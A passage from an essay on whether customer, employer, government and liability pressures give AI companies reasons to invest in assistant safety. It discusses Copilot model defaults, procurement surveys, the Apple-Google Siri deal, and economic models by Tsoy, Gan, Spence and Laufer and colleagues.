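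Much of the anger had nothing to do with flattery. In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), users describe the time they had spent learning GPT-4o's quirks and building their work around it, and complain that GPT-5 was less creative and less reliable. An experiment could test how much flattery mattered by giving people unlabeled versions of the same model, one more agreeable than the other, and tracking which one they went back to. It would need to last for weeks, because advice that feels supportive on the first day may turn out badly later.

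OpenAI loosened some of its restrictions. In October 2025, Altman said the company had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" to be careful about mental health. He promised a version that would have more of what people had liked about GPT-4o and would act like a friend if the user wanted. Rahimzadeh and colleagues found that opinion on Reddit recovered around the release of GPT-5.1, after the backlash against GPT-5. They measured what people wrote, so the recovery doesn't show that anyone had stopped using ChatGPT or come back to it.

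Surveys may underestimate demand for AI friendship and romance. Ash and colleagues found that people believed others were more interested in these uses than they admitted to being themselves, which suggests that they hide their interest because they fear how it looks. The same wish to look good could make them exaggerate how much they care about safety. If so, a company that relied on such surveys would overestimate demand for a cautious assistant and underestimate demand for an affectionate one.

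OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026 anyway, with about two weeks' notice. Defaults probably made that easier. When GPT-5 became the default in August 2025, everyone who had never picked a model moved to it automatically, and only those who preferred the old one had a reason to protest. A company can use the same inattention that keeps people on a bundled product to make its assistant safer or less safe, as long as so few users object that it is willing to lose them.

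## Employers, governments and device makers as buyers

The accountant's employer can cancel Copilot, though she can't. Microsoft first decided which models to offer, then the employer's purchasing department chose the office suite, and its IT department decides which companies' models Copilot may use. Organisations therefore make most of the choices that could reward a safer model, so their buying criteria matter more than hers.

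### How Apple and Microsoft chose their models

In January 2026, Apple and Google announced that Apple's next models, including those behind a new Siri, would be based on Gemini. The companies said in a joint statement (Google, 2026) that Apple had chosen "the most capable foundation" after a careful evaluation. They also promised to keep Apple's privacy standards, but didn't mention how safely the models behave.

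Price seems to have mattered too. MacRumors' *New Siri* (2026) quotes Bloomberg reporter Mark Gurman as saying that Apple first planned to rebuild Siri around Claude. By his account, Anthropic wanted several billion dollars a year, and the price would have doubled annually for three years. Apple planned to pay Google about $1 billion a year, according to Bloomberg's *Apple, Google Confirm Multiyear Deal for AI Technology, Siri* (2026).

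Suppose Claude had cost Apple $2 billion in the first year and the price had doubled in each of the next two years. The three years would have cost $14 billion, compared with $3 billion for Gemini. If the two had been equal in every other way, Apple would have had to value Claude's safety at $11 billion more than Gemini's to choose it. Anthropic's grade in the Future of Life Institute's 2026 index was only one step above Google DeepMind's.

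Siri's users don't get the same Gemini as Google's customers. Craig Federighi, Apple's software chief, told reporters that Apple uses none of the models Google provides to its own customers (Miller, 2026, *Craig Federighi details Apple's collaboration with Google for Siri AI*). Apple describes five models that it built with Google. It also describes its own safety work, which includes separate guardrail models and native speakers who try to provoke bad answers in their languages. A device maker can therefore make a model safer or less safe than the one it bought, so Gemini's test results may not apply to Siri.

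Apple publishes little that outsiders can check. Its graders preferred the new server model's answers on 64.7% of text prompts and the old model's on 8.7%. Apple gives no figures for responsible behaviour, saying only that its latest models "show significant progress".

When Microsoft (2025) added Claude to Copilot, it cited customer choice and "the best AI innovation from across the industry". A year later, Charles Lamanna, the executive in charge of Copilot, made a similar case in *Bringing Claude models in Microsoft Copilot into the EU Data Boundary* (2026) and added that European customers' data would stay in Europe. Neither announcement presents Claude as the safer model.

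The reasons Apple and Microsoft gave publicly are weak evidence of what they tested in private. Microsoft could hardly advertise Claude as safer while selling OpenAI's models in the same product. But the announcements suggest what both companies thought would impress their customers.

Microsoft also no longer has to choose a single model for Copilot. Copilot can now choose automatically between Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, picking the most appropriate model for the job (Quickenden, 2026, *New models and auto-routing come to M365 Copilot*). If "appropriate" covers only quality and speed, Copilot won't select a model more often because it is safer.

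### What administrators can switch off

An employer that distrusts one AI developer can block its models without giving up Word and Excel. Administrators can allow a developer's models for everyone, for nobody or for chosen groups. If they block Claude, Anthropic loses the usage while Microsoft keeps the subscription, so the pressure falls on the model's developer. How much money Anthropic loses depends on its contract with Microsoft.

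According to itelio's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, the control applies to a whole provider, so an administrator generally can't allow one of a provider's models and block another. Anthropic's most advanced models are an exception because they have a separate switch.

Administrators also have defaults, and may overlook them just as users do.

| Models in Copilot | Customers | If the administrator does nothing |
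|---|---|---|
| Claude | Most businesses outside Europe | On since January 2026 |
| Claude | Businesses in the EU, the UK and EFTA countries such as Norway | On from 9 December 2026 |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Businesses | Off |
| OpenAI's models, run by OpenAI | Eligible businesses | On since 24 July 2026 |

The European change comes at short notice. On 5 November, Lamanna wrote that Claude was off by default in the EU. Nine days later, Topedia Blog's *Anthropic models in Microsoft Copilot move into the EU Data Boundary* (2026) warned administrators that Microsoft would turn it on unless they had explicitly refused. Britain gets the same default on the same day, according to *Claude goes on by default for UK Copilot users from 9 December* (Constantin, 2026). Some newer customers in both places already had Claude on in Excel and PowerPoint, because Microsoft made that the default for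 organisations created after 25 March.

Administrators had even less time to decide about the models that OpenAI runs on its own computers. Microsoft's *OpenAI models will soon be available as a subprocessor* introduced the setting on 9 July, switched off. It was due to switch on for every user fifteen days later, according to Topedia Blog's *OpenAI as a subprocessor for Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Studio*. ChangePilot's *OpenAI as a Copilot subprocessor* notes that another Microsoft notice had described the feature as opt-in. An administrator who had read only that notice could reasonably have done nothing, expecting the setting to stay off.

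An employer that blocks Claude in Copilot may also lose features. Microsoft warns that some features work only with Anthropic's models. In January, the advisory firm Directions on Microsoft (2026) expected no loss because Claude was optional, but Microsoft has since put Claude into more of Copilot, so blocking it probably removes more features now.

According to Microsoft's guidance, Copilot will show an on-screen sign when it uses Claude, so the accountant may at least learn which company's model answered her.

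Fable 5 and Mythos 5 stay off because Anthropic requires that it store the data people send to them, and Microsoft's usual data protection terms don't cover that storage. The models' capabilities have little to do with it. Stored conversations can help a developer find people who misuse a powerful model, which protects outsiders. But a cautious employer might refuse the storage because it creates another copy of the accountant's client files, which someone could steal.

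### What employers look for

Surveys of business buyers usually cover data security but seldom other aspects of model safety. In a survey by the research firm Futurum, 52% of respondents named technical expertise among their main criteria for choosing an AI supplier, 51% named data handling and privacy, and 45% named price. Verdantix's *Global Corporate Survey 2026* found that buyers of AI agents put security credentials and integration with other systems first.

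Gartner's online poll *When you evaluate AI software vendors, what is your top priority* had only 70 respondents. Performance and accuracy got 36% of the votes, integration 29%, and data privacy and security 23%. The poll had no option for a model that gives dangerous advice less often or refuses to help criminals, so anyone with that priority had to choose "other", which got 1%.

An older survey suggests more demand for safety. Willison (2024) quotes the investment firm Menlo Ventures, which found that 46% of organisations gave "security and safety considerations" as a reason for moving to a new model, slightly more than gave price or performance. Because the survey combined security and safety in one answer, it doesn't distinguish firms worried about leaked files from those worried about bioweapons. Menlo had also invested in Anthropic, which promotes itself as a safety-focused company.

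Who takes part in buying may explain part of this emphasis, since a security officer is likely to ask where the data goes, while a teacher might ask what the assistant says to a distressed student. In a 2025 survey by EDUCAUSE, an association for university technology staff, technology departments took part in buying AI at 94% of institutions, and cybersecurity and privacy staff did at 85%. Teaching and learning departments were involved less often, although respondents regularly ranked teaching and learning as the area AI affects most.

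Employers also worry about lawsuits, and Microsoft takes on some of that risk by contract. Under its copyright commitment, it will defend customers against certain copyright claims, whether Copilot is using Claude or OpenAI's models. This shifts some of the reason to compare the models on copyright from employers to Microsoft. The commitment doesn't cover a wrong tax answer that costs an accountant's client money.

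Insurers could make employers more careful. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. A business whose policy includes such an exclusion has to pay those claims itself. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up, instead links insurance for AI agents to an audit against its own standard. If a safer agent costs less to insure, its buyer saves money even if they don't care about safety. But an insurer prices only the claims it might have to pay, so harm that nobody can trace to the policyholder won't affect the premium.

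Organisations that block an assistant tend to do so over data security. The European Parliament turned off built-in AI features on members' work devices in February 2026 because its IT staff couldn't guarantee the security of data those features sent to outside servers. In March 2024, the US House of Representatives banned its staff from using Copilot, fearing it would leak House data to unapproved cloud services. Eighteen months later, the House announced it would offer Copilot to up to 6,000 staff, with stronger data protections.

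The House did most of what individual users rarely manage to do. It had a clear objection, could remove every user at once, and came back when the product met its terms. The ban may have changed little, because Microsoft was already planning a version for government, but Microsoft at least knew the reason for it.

Buyers who want good data security may still not get it. Microsoft advertises that Copilot respects the labels companies put on confidential files, whereas ChatGPT can't open the encrypted ones. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Takes Aim at ChatGPT* largely accepts Microsoft's case, but mentions a bug that let Copilot read sensitive emails and include their content in its answers.

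Employers sometimes leave an assistant, but usually for reasons other than safety. Nearly half of the business buyers in a survey described by Supply Chain Dive had changed software provider to get better AI features. In mid-2025, more customers of the payments company Ramp were cancelling chatbot subscriptions such as ChatGPT. The Information suggests that they may have preferred the Gemini and Copilot features they already had at no extra charge. The share of Ramp's customers paying for AI products fell only slightly, from 42.5% to 42%. But if that explanation is right, businesses can leave a chatbot for a bundled rival without comparing the two on safety.

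### What governments ask for

Governments often start with data security as well. When Microsoft turned Claude on for most businesses in January 2026, it left Claude out of its US government clouds because Anthropic's service there had no FedRAMP certification. FedRAMP, the federal programme that checks the security of cloud services, can keep a careless supplier away from government files, but it doesn't measure how a model answers questions.

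Other American rules require testing. In April 2025, the White House's Office of Management and Budget gave agencies a year to start testing "high-impact" AI before use, assessing its effects and monitoring it afterwards. AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions with serious consequences for people, such as whether someone gets a benefit. The rule would mostly not apply to an assistant that drafts emails.

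In December 2025, the same office told agencies to obtain documents from companies that sell them language models, including an acceptable-use policy and a summary of the model's training, known risks and test results. The aim was to enforce President Trump's order that the government buy only "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral models. An agency could also use these documents to compare the safety of models.

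In March 2025, a network of public buyers backed by the European Commission updated its model contract clauses for AI. The clauses require AI suppliers to manage risks and document their systems, but each public authority decides whether to use them.

Some local governments ask AI suppliers to fill in a factsheet about their product. The quality of a factsheet depends on the company that writes it, so an authority that wants honest answers needs someone who can spot evasive ones. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026) asked suppliers whether such a requirement might deter them from bidding. That is a sensible worry, because a large supplier can assign a compliance team to the form, while a small one may give up.

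Some government buyers want fewer limits on AI. In its January 2026 AI strategy, the Pentagon told officials to write "any lawful use" into AI contracts. The dispute that led some people to delete ChatGPT followed within weeks. Restricting how customers may use a model is one way to protect outsiders, but a supplier that does so can lose a very large customer.

Governments accept bundles too. In September 2025, Microsoft agreed to include Copilot free for up to a year for federal agencies on its top government plan. Those agencies could turn on Copilot without comparing it to other assistants, which they would have had to do before paying for one.

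### Whether large buyers can do better than users

A large employer can test models much faster than one user can. To tell apart two models that rarely fail, the accountant would need 32 years with each, but 10,000 colleagues working at the same rate would need little more than a day with each. The employer would still have to recognise the failures. At a minute per answer, one person would need more than four years to check both sets of answers, so the employer would need automatic marking, which also makes errors.

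A large buyer also has more money to withhold than an individual subscriber. At the list price of $360 a year, cancelling 10,000 paid Copilot licences would cost Microsoft $3.6 million a year, as much as OpenAI would lose if 15,000 people cancelled $20 monthly subscriptions. The buyer can also explain why it is leaving, which individual subscribers usually can't do when they cancel.

Large buyers seem to get what they ask for. Until now, European companies that wanted Claude in Copilot had to let Microsoft send their data outside its EU Data Boundary, the area where it promises to keep European customers' data. Lamanna says the move into Europe means they no longer have to choose between using Claude and keeping their data there. Microsoft made the move even though, by his account, its commitments already went beyond what regulation requires. Buyers might also get fewer harmful answers if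 they asked for them, but there is little sign in the surveys that they do.

These buyers can also find it hard to switch models. The investment firm a16z, which surveys technology chiefs at large companies, reported in 2025 that they had begun to evaluate AI more rigorously and pay more attention to benchmarks, but that complex workflows were making it more expensive to switch. a16z's *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race* found that these costs were still rising. Many of OpenAI's customers kept using older models because they "work well enough". That may make business sense, but older models don't get the safety improvements in newer ones.

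More hopefully, 81% of the 600 technology chiefs surveyed by Dataiku, which sells software for managing AI, expected to rely on two or more model providers in 2026. But a company that uses Claude for programming and OpenAI's models for customer service may still be unable to replace either quickly. Getting both through Copilot makes it easier to change models but leaves the company just as dependent on Microsoft. TechRadar's *OpenAI models are the favorites for enterprise users right now* reports that Copilot is far ahead of Gemini for Workspace among large companies, so few of them seem likely to leave the suite over the model inside it.

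An employer's bad choice can also affect its whole workforce at once. If the accountant's IT department picks a model that invents tax rules, nobody in the firm has a different assistant to check its answers against, unless staff use their own.

A large business has no more reason than a small one to protect outsiders, because businesses of any size, like the travel agency in Tsoy's paper, pay to avoid errors that hurt themselves. A government answers to the people scammers target, so it has a better reason to set terms that protect them, as long as the officials who buy AI see that as their job.

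The Australian government requires a five-star safety rating for its cars. In a few short contract terms, an employer or ministry could similarly require a minimum score for each kind of harm and a new test whenever the supplier changes the model, and reserve the right to cancel if the score falls. However, nobody yet publishes such a score for Copilot.

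## When lost customers would lead a company to spend more on safety

Suppose somebody publishes a safety score for Copilot that is worse than a rival's. Microsoft then has to decide whether to pay for the safety work needed to improve the score. If Microsoft cares only about profit, it will pay when the customers it would otherwise lose are worth more than the work costs.

### Putting a figure on the loss

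The profit a company risks each year by being less safe than a rival is roughly:

profit at risk = users × share who reconsider × share who know of the safety gap × share who then switch × profit per user

In a hypothetical example, an assistant has 100 million users who each bring in $20 of profit a year. If 10% of users reconsider their choice, 20% of that group know that a rival is safer, and 10% of those who know switch, the company loses 200,000 users and $4 million in profit a year. It would gain by spending $3 million a year to match the rival's safety, but not by spending $10 million.

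| Invented case | Reconsider | Know of the gap | Switch | Profit per user | Profit at risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10% | 20% | 10% | $20 | $4 million |
| Everyone has to choose | 100% | 20% | 10% | $20 | $40 million |
| Everyone has to choose and understands a safety label | 100% | 100% | 10% | $20 | $200 million |
| Free assistant in a paid suite | 10% | 20% | 10% | $0.10 | $20,000 |
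| Free assistant, and everyone has to choose | 100% | 20% | 10% | $0.10 | $200,000 |

A forced choice could therefore add at most $36 million to the original $4 million. The real addition would probably be much smaller. People who reconsider only because a screen makes them are likely to know and care less about safety than people who reconsider on their own, and hardly any Google users switched when they had to choose in the search experiment.

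The accountant's case is near the bottom of the table because Microsoft keeps her employer's subscription whichever assistant she uses. Choice screens and labels can't put much pressure on a company when the users who respond to them bring it no profit.

The formula leaves some things out. A customer who would have stayed five more years is worth $100 to the company, not $20. A company that closes the gap may win customers from rivals as well as keeping its own. It may also value free users for their data or because a large audience impresses investors. But a safer model that refuses more requests could drive some people away. The formula is more useful for comparing cases than for predicting what any company will lose.

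### The customers whose preferences count

The economist Michael Spence showed in 1975 why a company with market power may choose the wrong level of quality even when customers can see how good the product is. The company chooses quality to suit customers who are close to leaving, because their decisions affect its sales. It can learn little from prices about how much its more committed customers value quality.

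Suppose a safety improvement costs a company $10 per user each year and saves users an average of one cent per question in avoided harm. It is worth $1 a year to someone who asks 100 questions and $50 to someone who asks 5,000. If half the users are of each kind, the average benefit is $25.50, well above the cost. But the light users are the ones who might leave, and they will pay only $1 more. If the company charges everyone the same price and wants to keep the light users, it would lose $9 a year on each user by making the improvement, so it doesn't.

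*Product Safety, Contracts, and Liability* (Hua and Spier, 2019) applies this argument to dangerous products. Heavy users of Facebook and Amazon, for example, get more out of the service but are also more likely to suffer from a data leak. The company could promise to compensate anyone it harms. But heavy users would claim most often, so the promise would amount to a discount for the people willing to pay most. The company therefore disclaims liability and spends too little on safety. Hua and Spier find that this problem can persist even if the company sells several versions of the product.

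A company may also spend more on safety than its average user would want if the users about to leave are beginners. On tax questions, for example, a beginner gets less from the assistant than an experienced accountant does and runs a greater risk, because the accountant can spot a wrong answer.

Defaults reduce the number of customers who are close to leaving. The people who do compare assistants may be mostly enthusiasts looking for better code or faster answers. If so, the company will compete on code quality and speed rather than safety.

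### Harm to people who aren't customers

Even if every user knew which assistant was safest and could switch for free, companies would still spend too little on protecting other people. Suppose a safeguard against scams costs $50 million a year. It saves the assistant's own users $10 million and everyone else $500 million. It is worth having, but users who think only of themselves would pay at most $10 million for it, leaving the company at least $40 million short.

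If 100 million users each paid an extra 40 cents, they would cover the shortfall. Many might be willing to pay that to prevent fraud. But any one of them could keep the 40 cents with almost no effect on the number of scams.

Bengio and colleagues add that companies have less reason to prevent harm that is delayed, spread thinly over many people or hard to trace to its source. They warn that a company that delays a release for more testing can lose customers to a less cautious rival. In the invented example, if a delay drove away 1% of the company's 100 million users, the company would lose $20 million a year, five times what it loses by being less safe. The fear of losing customers can therefore reduce spending on safety as well as increase it.

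### When one company buys its model from another

Microsoft and Apple both buy models for their assistants, so a safety improvement may require two companies to act. Tsoy analysed this arrangement in October 2026, using an economic model with one AI provider and several competing firms that buy access to its technology. The companies act in this order:

1. The provider decides how much to spend on making its AI model safer.
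2. Each firm bargains separately with the provider over the fee for access.
3. Each firm decides how much further safety training to do for its own use.
4. The firms decide how much to produce and compete for customers.

At each step, the companies maximise their profits and take the later steps into account. The firms bear the cost of accidents, through damaged reputations or penalties. The provider bears none directly, because it doesn't fully control how the firms train and use its model. A firm's cost for each unit it sells, before the access fee, is:

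cost = a + b / (k + n^ρ)^β

Here n is the amount of safety data the provider uses and k is the amount the firm adds. The exponent ρ is between 0 and 1 because the provider's general data is less useful for the firm's particular task. The exponent β describes how quickly more data reduces accidents, and b describes how much the avoidable accidents cost the firm. The remaining cost, a, covers production and the accidents that no amount of data would prevent.

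The provider has a reason to invest in safety because it bargains with the firms over fees in the second step. A safer model saves each firm money, so the firm is willing to pay more for access, and the two split the gain according to their bargaining power. Suppose the provider can save each of ten firms $1 million and has enough bargaining power to get half of that in higher fees. It would receive an extra $5 million, so it would do the safety work if that cost $3 million.

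If the work costs $7 million, the provider won't do it, even though the ten firms together would save $10 million. The firms would gain by jointly paying the provider more, but each bargains alone, so Tsoy concludes that the provider may underinvest. The provider invests more when it charges a flat subscription than when it charges by the amount of text the model processes, because usage charges lead firms to use the model less.

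Competition has the opposite effect on the firms. A firm that cuts its accident costs can sell more, partly at its rivals' expense, so each firm invests more than would maximise the industry's total profit. Tsoy's formulas can be used to estimate the excess. Suppose five firms sell close substitutes (0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1) and doubling the safety data halves the avoidable accident costs. If the provider contributes little, each firm will choose almost twice the level of safety data that would maximise the industry's total profit.

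More competition doesn't always lead to more safety, though, because it also lowers profits, which leaves each firm with less to gain from cutting its costs. Adding a firm can reduce the total safety investment behind each product when the market has few firms, but can increase it when there are already many, because the provider collects another fee for the same safety work.

For bundled assistants, the most important quantity in Tsoy's formula is b. If customers don't notice accidents, or can't leave when they do, the firm loses little from an accident and b is small. In the five-firm example, cutting b to a quarter of its value would halve the level of safety each firm chooses. The theory explains how pressure passes from an assistant's maker to the company that trains its model, but it assumes that the maker is already under some pressure.

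### What Tsoy's model leaves out

Tsoy assumes that the firms are alike, that AI doesn't let one of them drive out the others, and that extra safety training never makes the AI model less useful. If safer models sometimes refuse harmless requests, firms would invest less in safety than the theory predicts.

In an appendix, Tsoy considers a market with several providers and expects fees to fall but safety investment to stay the same. However, in that version each firm is paired with a provider before anyone invests in safety, so a provider can't attract firms by having the safer model. This assumption rules out the "race to the top" that Amodei hopes for, so the result is not evidence against it.

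Tsoy also excludes catastrophic risks. A company can't learn from a catastrophe the way a travel agency can learn from complaints about its chatbot, and most of the victims wouldn't be the company's customers.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, studies a race in which the harm could be catastrophic. Several AI companies compete for commercial leadership, and each gains from going faster but bears only part of the danger its speed adds. The race starts with AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In an illustrative scenario with three companies, the race takes 18 months, compared with 69 months under a common rule that maximises their joint payoff. If only one company slows down, the others slow down only partly, and the risk falls much less than under the common rule.

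Gan's model leaves customers out of the companies' payoffs, so it can't show whether customer pressure would slow the race. But it suggests that spending more on safety might not be enough. Making every company devote 25% of its computing power to safety, instead of 5%, reduces the risk of catastrophe from an assumed 75% to only 54%, while the common rule on speed reduces it to 4%. These figures depend heavily on the scenario and are not forecasts.

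### How a weak standard can backfire

A government could require a minimum level of safety instead of waiting for customers to demand it. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) show in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* that such a requirement can make a product less safe if it is weak and applies to the wrong company.

They consider a creator that builds a general AI model and a specialist that adapts it for a particular use. The two first agree how to share the revenue, which rises with the safety of the finished product. The creator then does some safety work, and the specialist adds more. The cost of this work rises with the square of the improvement in safety, so each further improvement costs more than the last.

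In a simple case where the creator and the specialist split revenue equally, the creator brings safety to 0.25 on an arbitrary scale and the specialist raises it to 0.50. If the government then requires the specialist's product to reach 0.49, safety falls to 0.49, even though the product already exceeded the requirement. The creator knows that the specialist must reach 0.49 whatever happens, so it does no safety work, and the specialist does only enough to meet the requirement. The creator's profit rises from about 0.19 to 0.25, while the specialist's falls almost to zero.

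Standards for both companies work much better. If the creator must reach 0.5 and the specialist 1, safety doubles and each company's profit rises to 0.25. Both would have liked this without regulation, but neither could trust the other to do the extra work. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why companies sometimes ask for regulation.

Tsoy finds no such backfiring, and attributes the difference to the earlier work's simple cost function and lack of competition between firms. The timing of the bargain probably matters too. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the companies fix their shares before the creator does any work, so the creator earns nothing extra by making the specialist's job easier. In Tsoy's model, the provider invests first and can then charge firms for the work it has saved them. A standard that covers only assistants may therefore be riskier where a long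 contract has already fixed the price of the underlying model.

### How liability changes the calculation

With liability, a less safe company risks paying damages as well as losing profit from customers who leave. Suppose the safety gap in the first example causes 1,000 serious injuries a year, a tenth of the victims win a claim, and the average payment is $100,000. The company pays $10 million in damages and loses $4 million in profit from customers, so a $10 million improvement that closes the gap is worth making. For the free assistant in a paid suite, nearly all the financial pressure to improve safety would come from claims. But if only one victim in a hundred can prove what caused the injury, the damages fall to $1 million and the improvement costs more than it saves.

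Some economists consider liability unnecessary when buyers can see how safe a product is, because they will pay more for a safer one. Hua and Spier think it is still needed when the buyers most at risk are also the most committed, because the company has little reason to satisfy them. The company would also disclaim liability in that case if it could, so the law has to prevent that.

Harm to outsiders also raises the question of whether the user or the company should pay. Hay and Spier (2004), in *Manufacturer Liability for Harms Caused by Consumers to Others*, argue that users should pay if they have the money, because this gives them a reason to be careful. If users can't pay in full, the manufacturer should cover the rest. Under that rule, if a scammer with $5,000 used an assistant to steal and spend $50,000, the assistant's maker would owe the victim $45,000.

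Holding the maker liable would give it a strong reason to block scams, but could also raise the price for honest users. Hay and Spier find that making only the user liable may be more efficient when users differ in wealth, or when those who would pay the most for the product are also the most likely to cause harm. With AI, making only the user liable would offer little protection against a scammer nobody can find.

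It may matter less than it seems whether the law holds the assistant's maker or the model's provider responsible. In Tsoy's analysis, moving part of a fixed liability from the makers to the provider changes only the fee, because the provider charges more to cover it. Adding liability gives both a stronger reason to invest in safety, but it also makes the business less profitable and so less worth improving. Tsoy expects the first effect to outweigh the second if safety work can prevent most of the accidents.

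### Minimum standards and the risk of driving companies out

A company that fails to meet a minimum standard could lose its whole market, not just the customers who care about safety. In the first example, it would lose $2 billion a year instead of $4 million. The company will therefore meet the standard even at considerable expense, as long as the government can check that it has. Tsoy assumes perfect enforcement, which is optimistic because rare failures are hard to measure.

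With that assumption, neither a standard for the provider nor one for the firms reduces total safety investment. A moderate standard for the provider can increase the industry's profit, because it requires the provider to do work that all the firms want but none will pay for alone.

The main objection to a strict standard is that it costs too much. Tsoy finds that it reduces profits, so firms may be slower to adopt AI and the provider may leave the market. People would then lose whatever benefits the technology would have brought. But a company's exit isn't always a loss to society. An assistant that does more harm to outsiders than good to its users may be profitable only because its maker doesn't pay for the harm.

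The objection is stronger for small companies. If testing costs $10 million a year, a company with 100 million users pays 10 cents per user, while one with a million users pays $10, half its profit in the earlier example. The smaller company might leave the market even if its model were the safest on sale, and customers would then have fewer alternatives.

Tsoy suggests subsidies as another way to increase safety investment, since they don't reduce profits, and taxes on the companies that benefit could cover part of the cost. A government could also pay for small companies' tests without lowering the standard. Lowering it would be hard to justify, because a model with few users can still help one of them do a great deal of damage.
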